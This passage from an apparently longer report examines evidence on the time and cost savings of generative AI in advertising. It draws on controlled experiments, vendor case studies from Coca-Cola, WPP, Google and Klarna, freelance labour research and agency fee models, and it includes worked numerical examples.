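Ju and Aral's participants were a cross-section of the public, so probably few of them made advertisements for a living. Professionals may benefit less, because they already have the skills the AI supplies. Chen and Chan (2024) tested this with expert and non-expert writers of advertising copy, and measured quality by clicks on social media. Experts did worse when a language model wrote the first draft than when they had no AI. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) reports that the drafts drew the experts towards generic solutions. Non-experts benefited when the model commented on copy they had written.

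In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the image generator Midjourney could slow professional designers down. The researchers asked 120 designers to make an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income area, as part of a real competition. They randomly assigned each designer to be allowed to use Midjourney while developing ideas, while executing the chosen idea, at both stages or not at all. Three design professionals then rated the work on a seven-point scale.

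Designers who had AI only while developing ideas scored 2.7 points higher for novelty at that stage, but took 12 minutes longer. Their lead shrank to about 1.6 points by the end, because designers without AI improved more during execution. Designers who had AI only during execution took nearly 15 minutes longer, and their work was not significantly more creative.

Hou and colleagues attribute the delay to "expertise fixation", meaning that experienced designers stick to familiar methods even when the tool works differently. In screen recordings, designers who had AI during execution made about 16 revisions each, compared with 13 for those without it. The extra revisions fit this explanation, but they could also be ordinary corrections.

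Another trial, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), found modest time savings from Figma Make, which builds and changes designs for apps and websites from written instructions. All four researchers work for Figma, the company that sells the tool. The participants were 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a digital product should do but do not usually design it. The researchers asked everyone to make three changes to a social media app, and gave half of each group the tool.

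People with the tool took about 20% less time on average. Most of the benefit went to the product managers, who saved almost 23 minutes over the three tasks. The designers saved seven and a half minutes by one estimate, which was barely significant, and three minutes by another, which was not significant. They clearly saved time only on the hardest task, a pop-up panel for comments, which took them 26% less time.

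These times cover only completed tasks, and many product managers could not finish the hardest one without the tool. Access to the tool raised the share of product managers who finished that task by 38 percentage points. The main benefit for them may have been being able to do a job that would otherwise have needed a designer.

An experiment with illustrators suggests that professionals may finish sooner rather than use the time AI saves to improve their work. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. One group could use an image generator for the second picture, and a control group worked without AI both times. Access to AI reduced the average time by 24 minutes and did not significantly change average quality. The pictures also did not become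 more alike, unlike the advertising copy in Ju and Aral's experiment.

With AI, the illustrators' pictures were as good after 15 minutes as their pictures without it were after an hour, but they improved little after the first hour. Many illustrators stopped at that point, despite prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for the best work. About 36% of the illustrators made a worse picture with AI than without it, and most of them also spent less time on the AI picture. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI weakened the motivation to keep improving.

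The form any gain could take depended partly on each experiment's rules. Ju and Aral fixed the time and rewarded people for making more, so participants could use any time they saved to make extra advertisements. The illustrators had to make one picture and could stop when they liked, so they finished early.

### What the experiment leaves out

The think tank provided stock pictures, but no client commented on the advertisements during the 40 minutes. Teams could not change an advertisement after submitting it. They needed no outside approval, while an agency job can need 30 signatures. Ju and Aral later removed eight advertisements that might have broken rules on content, which was the closest the experiment came to a compliance check. They do not describe any brand rules, such as required colours or forbidden claims.

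These steps would reduce the percentage saving even if AI did not make them slower. If feedback, corrections and approval take ten minutes of an agency's working time for each advertisement, the total is 20.5 minutes for a human pair and 16.9 minutes for a person with AI, and the saving falls from 34% to 17%. The saving would disappear if the AI-assisted advertisements needed just under 14 minutes of this work instead of ten.

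A human pair cost $18 in basic pay, or $2.36 per advertisement. A person with an AI partner cost $9, or $1.56 per advertisement, excluding the cost of the AI. The difference was 80 cents per advertisement, compared with an average of $7.53 for each click on X. Agency staff earn much more than Ju and Aral's participants, so an agency could save more on each advertisement. But nobody bought these advertisements, so the experiment could not test whether clients would demand a lower price once they knew the work took less time.

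## Single campaigns and the savings quoted for them

Agencies and their clients usually quote savings for one finished campaign. Unlike the advertisements in Ju and Aral's experiment, these campaigns were made for clients who wanted them. But clients don't commission the same campaign both with and without AI, so the size of the saving depends on an estimate of what the campaign would have cost without it.

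### Twenty-six models and no photo shoot

The independent agency Copacino Fujikado used AI tools instead of live shoots for a campaign that needed videos and still pictures of 26 models in several locations. The campaign cost 26% of what the shoots would have cost, a saving of 74%, according to Digiday's *As AI alters cost of creative, indie agencies review how they charge*.

The shoots never took place, and Digiday does not name the client or explain how the agency made its estimate. An agency that often hires models and photographers can probably price a shoot fairly well, but it is less certain that the client would have paid that price. Digiday reports that AI lets the agency try ideas that used to be too expensive, and a campaign with 26 models could be one of them.

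It is also unclear which costs the 26% includes. Mike Hayward, the agency's chief creative officer, described the savings as money that would otherwise have gone to outside firms. The agency's own staff still had to generate, choose and correct the pictures, and the figure may not include their hours. Hattie Matthews, who runs another agency, Uncharted, told Digiday that her staff had to "patch together the bits that are good" in a film that used AI footage.

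Digiday does not report how well the campaign worked. Hayward said that clients' budgets had held steady and that the agency now gave them more material for the same billed hours. A client who saved 74% on one job may therefore have spent just as much over the year.

### Coca-Cola's Christmas films

Coca-Cola and its studios have given far more detail about their AI films. In 2024 the company remade "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 commercial of illuminated trucks driving through snow. It commissioned versions from three studios, and Secret Level's ran on television, according to PetaPixel's *Coca-Cola Uses AI Video to 'Reimagine' Its Classic Christmas Ad* (2024).

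Marketing Brew's *Inside the making of one of Coca-Cola's controversial holiday commercials* (2024) describes how another studio, Silverside AI, made its film. The team generated tens of thousands of frames and animated images with AI video tools, then used ordinary post-production software to fix problems such as the lettering on the trucks. A human choir sang the song. The job took about five months, from June to the November release.

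Silverside's founder, Rob Wrubel, said that AI could make production an "order of magnitude less expensive" than a traditional shoot, or roughly a tenth of the cost. He was talking about AI tools in general, and Marketing Brew gives no budget for the film. Coca-Cola also commissioned three films instead of one. If each cost a tenth as much as a shoot, the total saving compared with one shoot would be 70% rather than 90%.

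In 2025 Secret Level and Silverside each made a new version of Coca-Cola's Christmas ad. Coca-Cola's video about the production describes five AI specialists who went through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days, according to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025). At that rate, each specialist would have judged about 467 clips a day, or roughly one a minute for eight hours, with no days off and no time to write prompts. They may have rejected most clips at a glance, or had help that the video does not mention. The five also do not include the musicians or Coca-Cola's own marketing staff.

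Jason Zada, the founder of Secret Level, compared team sizes instead, saying that his film needed around 20 people rather than more than 50, the Marketing AI Institute reports. GameRevolution's *Coca-Cola's AI Christmas Ad Creator Defends It Amid Backlash* says the work took less than a month and included several versions and some hand-drawn touches. Nobody can calculate a saving in money from this without knowing how long the larger team would have worked and what its members would have earned.

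The 2025 schedules also benefited from the previous year's work. Both studios had already remade the same commercial with AI, so they had some idea of what would go wrong. Better software probably helped too, but the 30-day count doesn't account for what the teams learned in 2024.

Coca-Cola could also have shown the 1995 film again, which would have been cheaper than a new shoot. System1, a company that predicts the commercial effect of advertisements from the emotions of viewer panels, gave the film its maximum score of 5.9 stars (LBBOnline, 2023). System1's Jon Evans said that with such a hit, Coca-Cola did not strictly need a new Christmas advertisement.

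The 2024 AI film also scored 5.9, according to MediaPost, and so did the 2025 film, according to System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* (2025). Because all three reached the top of the scale, the test cannot show whether any was better than the others. The AI films may have cost much less than a traditional remake, but they cost more than a repeat would have and brought no measured improvement. Coca-Cola may still have valued having something new to show.

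The scores also seem to conflict with the public's reaction, but ordinary viewers could have enjoyed the films while people who cared about AI disliked them. People on social media called the 2024 campaign "soulless garbage", and the University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) cites the 2025 film as one that people mocked. The 2024 panel, however, did not know that the film was made with AI, and few people on the 2025 panel mentioned it. System1 attributes the high score mainly to the familiar trucks, music and snow.

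In November 2026 Coca-Cola launched "Enjoy Joy", which shows families and friends at seasonal gatherings. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a change of course after the backlash. *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (Reason Why, 2026) reports that the company did not use AI this time because of the lukewarm reception. Coca-Cola's own announcement, *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), gives no such reason and does not mention AI.

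The company has not given up AI altogether. Its Fanta brand ran an AI-made Halloween advertisement in October, which Foley (2026) disliked in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*. If criticism prompted the change at Christmas, lower production costs did not outweigh that criticism for the company's best-known campaign.

### WPP's figures on Google's website

In *The new creative math*, on Google's website for advertisers, Rolfe and Horwitz make a larger claim, of time savings between 50% and 70% and 2.5 times as many assets (finished pieces of advertising material, such as pictures or videos) without more staff or hours. The figures come from 2025 internal data from WPP, a holding company that owns many agencies, not from Google's own marketing department. Horwitz works for WPP and Rolfe for Hogarth, WPP's production company.

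This is a seller's account of its own tools. WPP sells work made with its platform, WPP Open, which runs partly on Google's AI. In October 2025, WPP committed to spend $400 million on Google technology as part of a five-year deal, according to Google Cloud's *WPP and Google Forge Groundbreaking Partnership to Redefine Marketing With AI* (2025).

The main example is a set of 15 promotional videos that WPP delivered for Verizon, an American phone company, in 70% less time. Rolfe and Horwitz do not say which earlier campaign or estimate the 70% is measured against, and they give no costs. They describe the general saving both as "time efficiency gains", which suggests working hours, and as "faster delivery", which suggests turnaround time.

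If the two headline figures refer to working hours, they may describe the same saving twice. Staff who make 2.5 times as many assets in the same hours spend 60% less time on each, which is the middle of the range from 50% to 70%. In that case, no hours are left over and the wage bill does not fall. Rolfe and Horwitz accept this and write that the future is "not about cost-cutting" but about reinvesting what AI saves. They also say that Verizon's wider use of AI allowed WPP to triple the number of assets. If each asset took 70% less work, making three times as many would take 90% of the original hours.

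The claim also varies between publications. In its announcement of the deal, Google Cloud gave "up to 70% efficiency gains" and a 2.5-fold acceleration in "asset utilisation", which could mean how many assets clients use, not how many WPP makes. Campaign Asia's *WPP bets on $400 million Google AI alliance* said the tools were expected to cut production times by up to 70% and double utilisation. Both replaced a range with a maximum, and the Campaign Asia article also presented a result as a forecast.

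The figures for Google's own marketing come from Google, WPP and the company behind the advertising tool Pencil. Google's figures appear in Bardaune's *Inside Google Marketing*, WPP's in *Google Pixel launch*, which is about a phone, and Pencil's in *Google is Adapting its Workflows to Take Advantage of AI*.

| Google's marketing work | Reported by | Change in cost | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
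| Pixel 9a phone in Japan | Bardaune | 15% lower | Not given |
| More than 90 campaigns worldwide | Bardaune | Not given | Production at least 30% shorter |
| Pixel launch in four regions | WPP | 23.5% lower per asset, 17% lower overall | 14% faster from brief to asset |
| Trial for Google's advertising products | Pencil | 80% lower per asset | 25% less time creating assets |
| Trial for YouTube Shorts in India | Pencil | From $748 to $262 per asset | From 12 weeks to two |

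All three companies sell AI or AI-based services. In another article on Google's website, also titled *Inside Google Marketing*, Bailey told advertisers they could build similar tools with Google Cloud and Gemini, Google's AI model. Even so, most of these time savings are well below 50%.

The choice of measure can also make a saving look larger. WPP introduces the Pixel launch by saying that its platform cut launch costs by 23.5%, but that was the fall in cost per asset, and the total cost fell by 17%. If both figures use the same starting point, the number of assets must have risen by about 8.5%, which offset more than a quarter of the saving from the lower cost per asset.

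In Pencil's trial for Google's advertising products, the cost of a still picture fell from over $100 to under $5, a cut of at least 95%. But Pencil reports the reduction as 80%, perhaps because it included other costs. The time people spent creating assets fell by only 25%, although the tool could produce one in seconds, so most of the remaining time must have gone to work other than generating pictures.

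### Costs and failures that disappear

The low price of one more picture can leave out a large cost of preparation. Digiday reports that the consumer goods company Unilever took most of a year to set up its system for making assets with Pencil. If a company spent $100,000 on such a system and made 1,000 assets, preparation would add $100 to each, 20 times the $5 price in Google's trial. If it made 100,000 assets, preparation would add only $1 to each. When staff learn the tools in their own time, the hours they spend experimenting don't appear in any budget.

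Supervision is also easy to leave out of the quoted savings. Wrubel said that with AI, Silverside held creative reviews "almost hourly". Quick drafts make this possible, but every review takes up the attendees' time. In its account of another Google trial, Pencil recommends fixing the templates in advance, but somebody has to design them and decide which parts of an advertisement the tool may change.

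Companies also choose which jobs to publicise. Google's website has other success stories, such as Veryser's *How Lysol slashed production costs by 80% and hit 10X speed*, about a cleaning brand. Such stories are weak evidence of what AI saves on an ordinary job. Suppose an agency tries AI on ten jobs of equal size. It saves 70% on one and 20% on each of four, saves nothing on three, and spends 20% more than usual on each of two. Its average saving is 11%, but it can truthfully publish a case study with a saving of 70%.

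Surveys of agencies can repeat the problem when they quote only the top of a range. In exchange4media's *Smarter, cheaper, faster* (2025), Indian agencies reported savings of "up to 50-60%". The article supports this figure with a remark by Sanjeev Jasani, a former executive at the agency Cheil India, that a television commercial that used to cost 2 to 2.5 million rupees now costs 400,000 to 500,000. That is a cut of 75% to 84%, more than the reported maximum.

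Even if the quoted saving per asset is accurate, total spending may not fall. The YouTube Shorts team paid $262 for an asset that used to cost $748. If it ordered three times as many, it would spend $786 for every $748 it spent before. Pencil advertises "virtually unlimited volume" as a benefit of the new method. It also says that another Google team, which markets the Chrome browser, put the money it saved into larger projects.

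### Work that was too expensive before

A company that spends its savings from AI on more advertisements may still benefit, even if its total spending stays the same, because it may be able to make something useful that it could not have afforded before. Google's Japanese campaign had versions for all 47 of the country's prefectures, featuring local foods and small businesses. For another campaign, Google made videos of two phones on more than 300 adventures, many suggested by followers on social media.

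Valuing such work at its old price, however, would overstate the savings. If filming each phone adventure by hand had cost $10,000, Google could say that it had saved almost $3 million. But no marketing department was likely to spend that much on 300 short comic films about phones, so this would not be a real saving. In Coca-Cola's *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025), Pratik Thakar, the company's head of generative AI, said that AI was "making what was previously impossible possible". If a film really was impossible before, there is no earlier cost from which to calculate a saving.

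The YouTube Shorts prices give a better idea of how large the gain can be. If the team could have bought more assets at $748 each but chose not to, an extra asset was worth less than $748 to the team. If it buys one at $262, that asset must be worth at least $262. The team therefore gains between nothing and $486 on each extra asset, and saves the full $486 on each asset it would have bought anyway.

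This reasoning assumes that the team knows in advance what an advertisement is worth. Sales would be better evidence. Bardaune reports that 97% of the reaction to the phone videos was positive or neutral, but not whether people bought more phones. She also gives no sales figures for the 47 Japanese versions.

### Five questions to ask about a quoted saving

The table applies a short checklist to the campaign with 26 models. All the dollar amounts are invented to show how much the answers matter. The assumed cost of the live shoots is $100,000, which puts the cost of the AI campaign at $26,000.

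| Question | What Digiday reports | Effect in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the figure measure money, working hours or turnaround? | Money, for the whole campaign | The saving is $74,000 |
| What would the client have bought without AI? | Unknown | If it would have bought a $40,000 shoot with fewer models, the saving is $14,000 |
| Which costs are missing? | Unknown, but perhaps staff time and experiments | If these cost $8,000, the saving falls to $6,000 |
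| Who chose the example? | Probably the agency, whose overall saving is unclear | The saving may not apply to other jobs |
| What happened to the money? | Budgets held steady and clients got more assets | If the client spends the $6,000 on more versions, its total spending does not change |

The saving depends most on what the client would otherwise have done. If the client would have paid for the full shoot, the agency's missing $8,000 would only reduce the saving from $74,000 to $66,000. If it would have paid for the smaller shoot, the same $8,000 would remove more than half of the saving. The client does get 26 models instead of a few, which may be worth a good deal, but that benefit would not appear as a saving in its accounts.

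## Klarna's marketing department and its outside suppliers

Klarna, a payments company founded in Sweden that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, has published savings for its whole marketing department, not just one campaign, and stated what share of them it credited to AI. It has since listed its shares in New York, so outsiders can compare the claim with its later accounts.

### The announcement of May 2024

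Raptor Group's *AI helps Klarna cut marketing agency spend by 25%* reproduces Klarna's announcement. Klarna said that it had cut sales and marketing spending by 11% in the first quarter of 2024 while running more campaigns. It credited AI with 37% of the savings, or about $10 million a year. Of this, $6 million was saved on image production and $4 million on outside suppliers, including translation and production firms and social media agencies. Klarna was spending 25% less on these suppliers.

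The yearly figures are projections. Klarna saved $1.5 million on images in the first quarter, and at that rate it would save $6 million in a year. But Campaign Asia reported that the company "has saved" $6 million annually.

If the $10 million saved through AI is 37% of the total savings, Klarna was saving about $27 million a year, $17 million of it from causes other than AI. If that $27 million is 11% of what the department used to spend, the old budget was about $246 million a year, and AI cut the department's costs by about 4%. The 25% in the headline refers only to the suppliers' bill. That cut saved $4 million, so the whole bill had been about $16 million, or less than 7% of the department's spending.

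Klarna also said that developing an image now took seven days instead of six weeks. The seven days include checks for brand consistency, image quality and legal compliance. But Klarna did not publish the hours its staff worked on each image, and as with the shop voices, much of the six weeks may have been spent waiting.

### What the old image budget paid for

The $6 million has a firmer baseline than the 74% saving at Copacino Fujikado, which was measured against photo shoots that never took place. In Digiday's *How Klarna is using AI for cost savings*, Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, confirmed that the company had been spending $6 million in total on images, so it did not have to estimate the old cost.

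A saving of $6 million from a budget of $6 million would leave nothing to pay for pictures, but Sandström told Digiday that a sketch made with AI could still lead to a photo shoot, and that the AI tools cost "an absolute fraction" of an agency's fee. Klarna may have paid for these from another budget, or $6 million may have been the old budget and the saving somewhat smaller. Sandström was reading the chief executive's post about the figure for the first time, and did not know whether Klarna had an account with the picture library Getty.

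He was clearer about how AI saved money. Before, an idea might take three weeks and $100,000 of test shoots and storyboards to reach him, and he might then reject it. Now the team could sketch the idea within an hour and look at it together, which saves money even if the AI pictures are not good enough to publish. At $100,000 each, rejecting 15 ideas at the sketch stage would account for all of the first quarter's saving on images.

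Some of the work also moved from the suppliers to Klarna. Its designers and creative directors still worked on the images, and the company had added staff to build software on top of the AI tools. It had also built a writing tool, which it said let it use AI for 80% of its copywriting. Klarna has not published the cost of this labour. If, for example, each of the quarter's 1,000 images took five hours of staff time at $60 an hour, the total would be $300,000, a fifth of the $1.5 million saved. But there would be no extra cost if the designers had previously spent as long briefing agencies and correcting their work.

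Sandström said that Klarna was moving money from agencies, production and translation into buying media space, because only the advertisements themselves reach consumers. The savings therefore did not go directly to profit. The price of media space had not fallen. Sandström also said that Klarna had not cut marketing jobs, though the marketing staff had shrunk as people left and the company chose to hire in other areas.

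### Marketing costs in the later accounts

In the document it filed before its share listing, Klarna reported that its operating expenses fell from 2022 to 2024, both in absolute terms and relative to revenue. The newsletter Fintech Takes quotes the passage, which includes sales and marketing among the costs that fell relative to revenue. Other savings probably explain much of the fall before 2024, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022 and Klarna dates its "significant AI efficiencies" from 2024 in a timeline for investors.

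The table shows Klarna's marketing costs after that. The fourth-quarter figures come from Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the American stock market regulator, and the second-quarter figures from Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). All are adjusted costs, which leave out pay in shares.

| Quarter | Sales and marketing | Revenue | Marketing as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
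| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $91 million | $781 million | 11.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $106 million | $1,082 million | 9.8% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $83 million | $823 million | 10.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $111 million | $1,042 million | 10.7% |

Marketing costs rose in both comparisons. In the fourth quarter of 2025 they grew more slowly than revenue, even after Klarna removed the effects of currency changes and the sale of a business. In the second quarter of 2026 they grew faster, because Klarna advertised heavily in the United States around the football World Cup. In the first half of 2026, marketing expense, including share-based pay, was $233 million, up 27% from $184 million a year earlier. Revenue rose by 35%, so marketing fell from 12.1% of revenue to 11.3%.

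That fall may have little to do with marketing. Just over half of the growth in revenue came from interest on loans and from selling loans to investors. The rest came from transactions and services, mainly the fees that shops and consumers pay. As a share of transaction and service revenue alone, marketing costs rose slightly, from 16.4% to 16.9%. Neither ratio is obviously the right one, since advertising also brings in people who later borrow. But Klarna could lower the ratio to total revenue by selling more loans, even if its marketing became no more efficient.

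The original saving is also too small to find in these totals. It was $10 million a year, or $5 million per half-year, while Klarna's marketing expense rose by $49 million between the two half-years. The accounts do not divide that expense between agencies, production, media and staff. Klarna may still be saving the $10 million, or much more, or it may have gone back to its old suppliers. Outsiders can confirm only that total marketing expense is rising and that Klarna has chosen to advertise more.

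Klarna called the third quarter of 2026 its "investment quarter", in which it planned to spend on marketing before the sales this was meant to produce. Revenue grew by 12% that quarter, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026), much more slowly than in the first half. Part of the slowdown was expected, because Klarna had changed how it accounts for some loans.

### Half the staff, but most of the wage bill

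In November 2025 Klarna told investors that its total workforce had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, while yearly revenue per employee had risen from $344,000 to $1.1 million. By the end of 2025 revenue per employee was $1.24 million, which the company credited to "AI-enabled productivity".

Klarna's headcount fell by 47%, but its total staff costs fell by only 15%, from $696 million to $591 million, because the average cost per employee rose from $126,000 to $203,000. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, presented this increase as sharing the gains with the people who produced them. Some of it may come from a change in who works there, since losing mostly junior staff raises a company's average pay even if nobody gets a raise.

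These totals are weak evidence about marketing, because Klarna's largest published saving from AI is in customer service. In the same presentation, Klarna estimated that its AI assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and saved $58 million a year, almost six times the saving it had claimed in marketing. Revenue per employee also rises when a company lends more, and the figure excludes people who work for Klarna's suppliers.

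Klarna's change of policy also concerned customer service, not marketing. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human, and admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept using the assistant, and the estimate of 853 agents dates from after that interview. Still, the change suggests that savings announced early may not account for a loss of quality that appears later.

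### When one firm's saving is another firm's loss

The $4 million that Klarna saved on outside suppliers was revenue those suppliers lost. Adding up clients' reported savings without subtracting their suppliers' losses therefore overstates the gain to the economy. The economy gains only if AI frees labour, studios or other resources that then produce something else.

Suppose a client used to pay an agency 100 for a set of pictures and now makes equally good ones itself at negligible cost. The agency spent 70 of the 100 on staff and 20 on hiring a studio, and kept 10 as profit. The next table shows three possible outcomes, assuming that what people and studios earn reflects the value of what they produce.

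| | Staff and studio find equally well-paid work | Staff find work at half the pay, and the studio finds another customer | Staff and studio stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Agency's staff | 0 | −35 | −70 |
| Studio | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Agency's owners | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Economy | +90 | +55 | 0 |

The client can truthfully report a saving of 100 in every case. If the staff and the studio find equally well-paid work, the economy produces the same pictures as before plus something new worth 90. The other 10 is profit that has moved from the agency's owners to the client. If they stay idle, the economy produces nothing new, and the client's whole saving is money that other people have lost.

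One person can also go through all three outcomes in turn. A retoucher who loses a job may be unemployed for six months, then take worse-paid work, and later find a job as good as the old one. A study that stops after six months would find no gain from the released time, and one that begins three years later would miss the loss. The table also gives free time no value, although someone close to retirement might welcome it.

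How the client spends the 100 also matters. Klarna spent its savings on media space. If a television channel has a fixed number of advertising slots, an extra 100 from Klarna either pushes out another advertiser or raises the price of the slots. The channel's owners then receive money that used to go to photographers and translators, but there are no more programmes or advertising slots than before. The economy could still gain as much, because the photographers' time is available for other uses, but the gain would not come from the extra advertising.

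Klarna's 25% cut may combine several changes that would have different effects on the economy. Some suppliers may have lost work entirely, others may have kept it at a lower price, and Klarna's own staff may have taken over the rest. Paying a supplier less for the same hours doesn't free anyone to do other work, and neither does moving the work in-house if Klarna's staff spend as many hours on it as the agency did. Klarna has not named the suppliers or published how much of the cut came from each change.

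### Freelance writers and designers

Records from online freelance markets show more about the people who lose work, because they include jobs and payments from many clients. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Compared with freelancers in less exposed occupations, those in occupations such as copy-editing got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. The release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had a larger effect on freelancers who worked with images, reducing their jobs by 3.7% and their earnings by 9.4%. A good record with past clients did not protect freelancers from these losses.

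*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counts the jobs that clients advertised and reports larger falls. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to jobs that depend more on manual work. Image generators reduced advertisements for image work by 17%. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid better, but more freelancers competed for each one.

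The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because Hui and colleagues followed the jobs and income of individual freelancers, while Demirci and colleagues counted job advertisements, many of which never lead to a contract. A client who would once have advertised a small job, and perhaps hired nobody, may now try ChatGPT first. Both studies cover only the first months after the tools appeared, when they were far weaker than they are now.

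In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Teutloff and colleagues (2025) sorted freelance jobs into 116 groups by skill. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% relative to the earlier trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled. This is some evidence that clients spend part of what they save on other freelancers, though a translator who cannot program would gain little from that spending.

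*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) examines the same change from the clients' side, using American companies' payments up to the third quarter of 2025. Companies that had relied most on freelance websites before ChatGPT later spent less on them and more on AI. For every $100 they cut from freelance spending, they spent only about $3 more on AI. If AI replaced all of that work, they saved about $97, before counting the time their own staff spent writing prompts and fixing the output. Some companies may also have stopped buying the work or given it to employees, in which case the $3 figure understates the cost of replacing a freelancer.

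None of these four studies follows freelancers after they leave the market. Their records therefore don't show whether an illustrator who leaves Upwork has stopped working altogether or is still producing work in a salaried job.

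## Agency fees and who keeps the saving

Klarna was the client, so it could decide how to spend what it saved on suppliers. When an agency uses AI on a client's job, the contract between them determines who gets the saving. An agency that bills by the hour loses revenue when its staff work faster. One that charges a fixed price for the finished work keeps its revenue, at least until the client negotiates a lower price.

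### What agencies and clients want from AI

In April 2026 Forrester and the 4As polled nearly 200 decision makers at American marketing agencies, all vice-presidents or above, according to MediaPost's *4As, Forrester*. They found that 87% of agencies used generative AI and 50% used AI agents for marketing work. The most common aim for generative AI, given by 81%, was to make staff more productive, according to Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026). Some 65% hoped for better creative ideas.

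Forrester reports that cost efficiency is the benefit clients request most often (71%), ahead of marketing performance (49%) and revenue growth (27%). MediaPost describes the 27% as what agency respondents say about their clients, so the other two figures probably also come from agencies rather than clients.

These figures describe adoption and aims, not measured gains. An agency counts as a user whether it makes whole films with AI or only edits emails, and 74% of agencies use it to summarise documents and messages. The 81% that want more productive staff may not have achieved this. MediaPost quotes the survey report's statement that agencies are "harvesting the productivity of AI for margin", which implies that they keep at least some of the saving. Whether they can do so depends on how they charge.

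### How agencies charge

Under a time-based fee, the client pays for hours worked or for staff assigned to its account. Copacino Fujikado, which made the campaign with 26 models, charges only for the hours its staff work, so clients pay less when a job takes less time, according to Digiday. A client that pays for a fixed team all year has to wait for any saving until its contract comes up for renewal, when it can ask for a smaller team.

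Under an output-based fee, the client pays an agreed price for each piece of work, however long it takes. The agency Luquire began charging this way in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. A results-based fee depends on what the advertising achieves, such as higher sales. Agencies often combine it with another type of fee. Uncharted, for example, charges for the work it makes and earns more if that work helps the client reach a business goal agreed in advance.

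The type of fee also determines who takes the risk. If a job takes longer than expected, the client pays for the extra time under a time-based fee, and the agency does under an output-based one. With results-based fees, the agency also takes on risks it cannot control, such as a price cut by one of the client's rivals. Clients may not want results-based fees either. Munir Haddad, co-founder of the agency Kiosk, told Digiday that clients often end up preferring a price they know in advance.

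### One job under each fee

Suppose a job takes 100 hours. The agency bills $150 an hour and each hour costs it $90, so the client pays $15,000 and the agency keeps a margin of $6,000. AI then cuts the work to 70 hours and adds $300 in tool costs.

The agency's margin now depends partly on what it does with the other 30 hours. If it sells them to another client or takes them off the payroll, this job no longer has to cover their cost. If the staff sit idle, the agency still pays them $2,700 for those hours. The table also includes an invented results-based fee, with a base price of $12,000 and a $6,000 bonus if the client meets its sales target.

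| Fee | Client pays with AI | Margin before AI | Margin with AI, freed hours resold or off the payroll | Margin with AI, staff idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | $10,500 | $6,000 | $3,900 | $1,200 |
| Fixed price | $15,000 | $6,000 | $8,400 | $5,700 |
| Results-based, target missed | $12,000 | $3,000 | $5,400 | $2,700 |
| Results-based, target met | $18,000 | $9,000 | $11,400 | $8,700 |

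In every row, saving time on a job benefits the agency only if the price holds and the freed hours are either resold or removed. With a time-based fee and idle staff, cutting the work on the job by 30% reduces the agency's margin by 80%.

If the agency no longer pays wages for the 30 hours saved, it and the client together gain $2,400, which is those wages minus the cost of the tools. The fee only determines how they split this gain, and the agency keeps all of it under a fixed price. A time-based fee saves the client $4,500, of which $2,100 comes out of the agency's previous margin. If the staff are still paid but sit idle, the two sides together lose the $300 spent on the tools.

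Reselling the hours is better for the agency than the table shows, because the other job also earns a margin. At the usual rate, 30 hours add $1,800 of margin. The agency's total margin is then $5,700 under a time-based fee and $10,200 under a fixed price. The $5,700 is its old margin minus the cost of the tools, so an agency with a queue of clients can bill by the hour and lose very little from AI.

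If the agency no longer pays for the freed hours, any price between $12,600 and $15,000 leaves both sides better off. The agency earns more than its old margin, and the client pays less than before. An agency that bills by the hour could reach $12,600 by raising its rate from $150 to $180. If staff sit idle during the freed hours, however, the agency would need to charge $15,300 to earn its old margin, which is more than the client originally paid.

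Saving 30 hours on a job is hard to turn into lower staff costs, because 30 hours is less than a week's work for one person. If each employee works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs to save 30 hours on about 53 jobs in a year to do without one employee, and the savings must be in work that the remaining staff can redistribute among themselves. Under a fixed price, clients can also use up the gain by asking for more. Just under 27 hours of unpaid changes would eliminate the $2,400 gain.

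### Do the freed hours leave the payroll?

Agencies are cutting jobs. In a survey of 213 agency professionals for Basis' *2026 Advertising Agency Report* (2026), 40% said their agency had laid people off in the past 12 months. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* put the average cut in agency headcount at 8% in 2025 and forecast 15% for 2026. The 8% cut is close to the fall in hours worked in advertising and related services in 2025.

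AI may not be the main reason agencies are cutting staff. In the Basis survey, 65% of respondents said that at least one client had taken work in-house during the year, which also reduces the number of people an agency needs. Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* reports that only 8% of British agencies directly blame AI for staff cuts, and lists mergers and cost-cutting by holding companies among the other causes.

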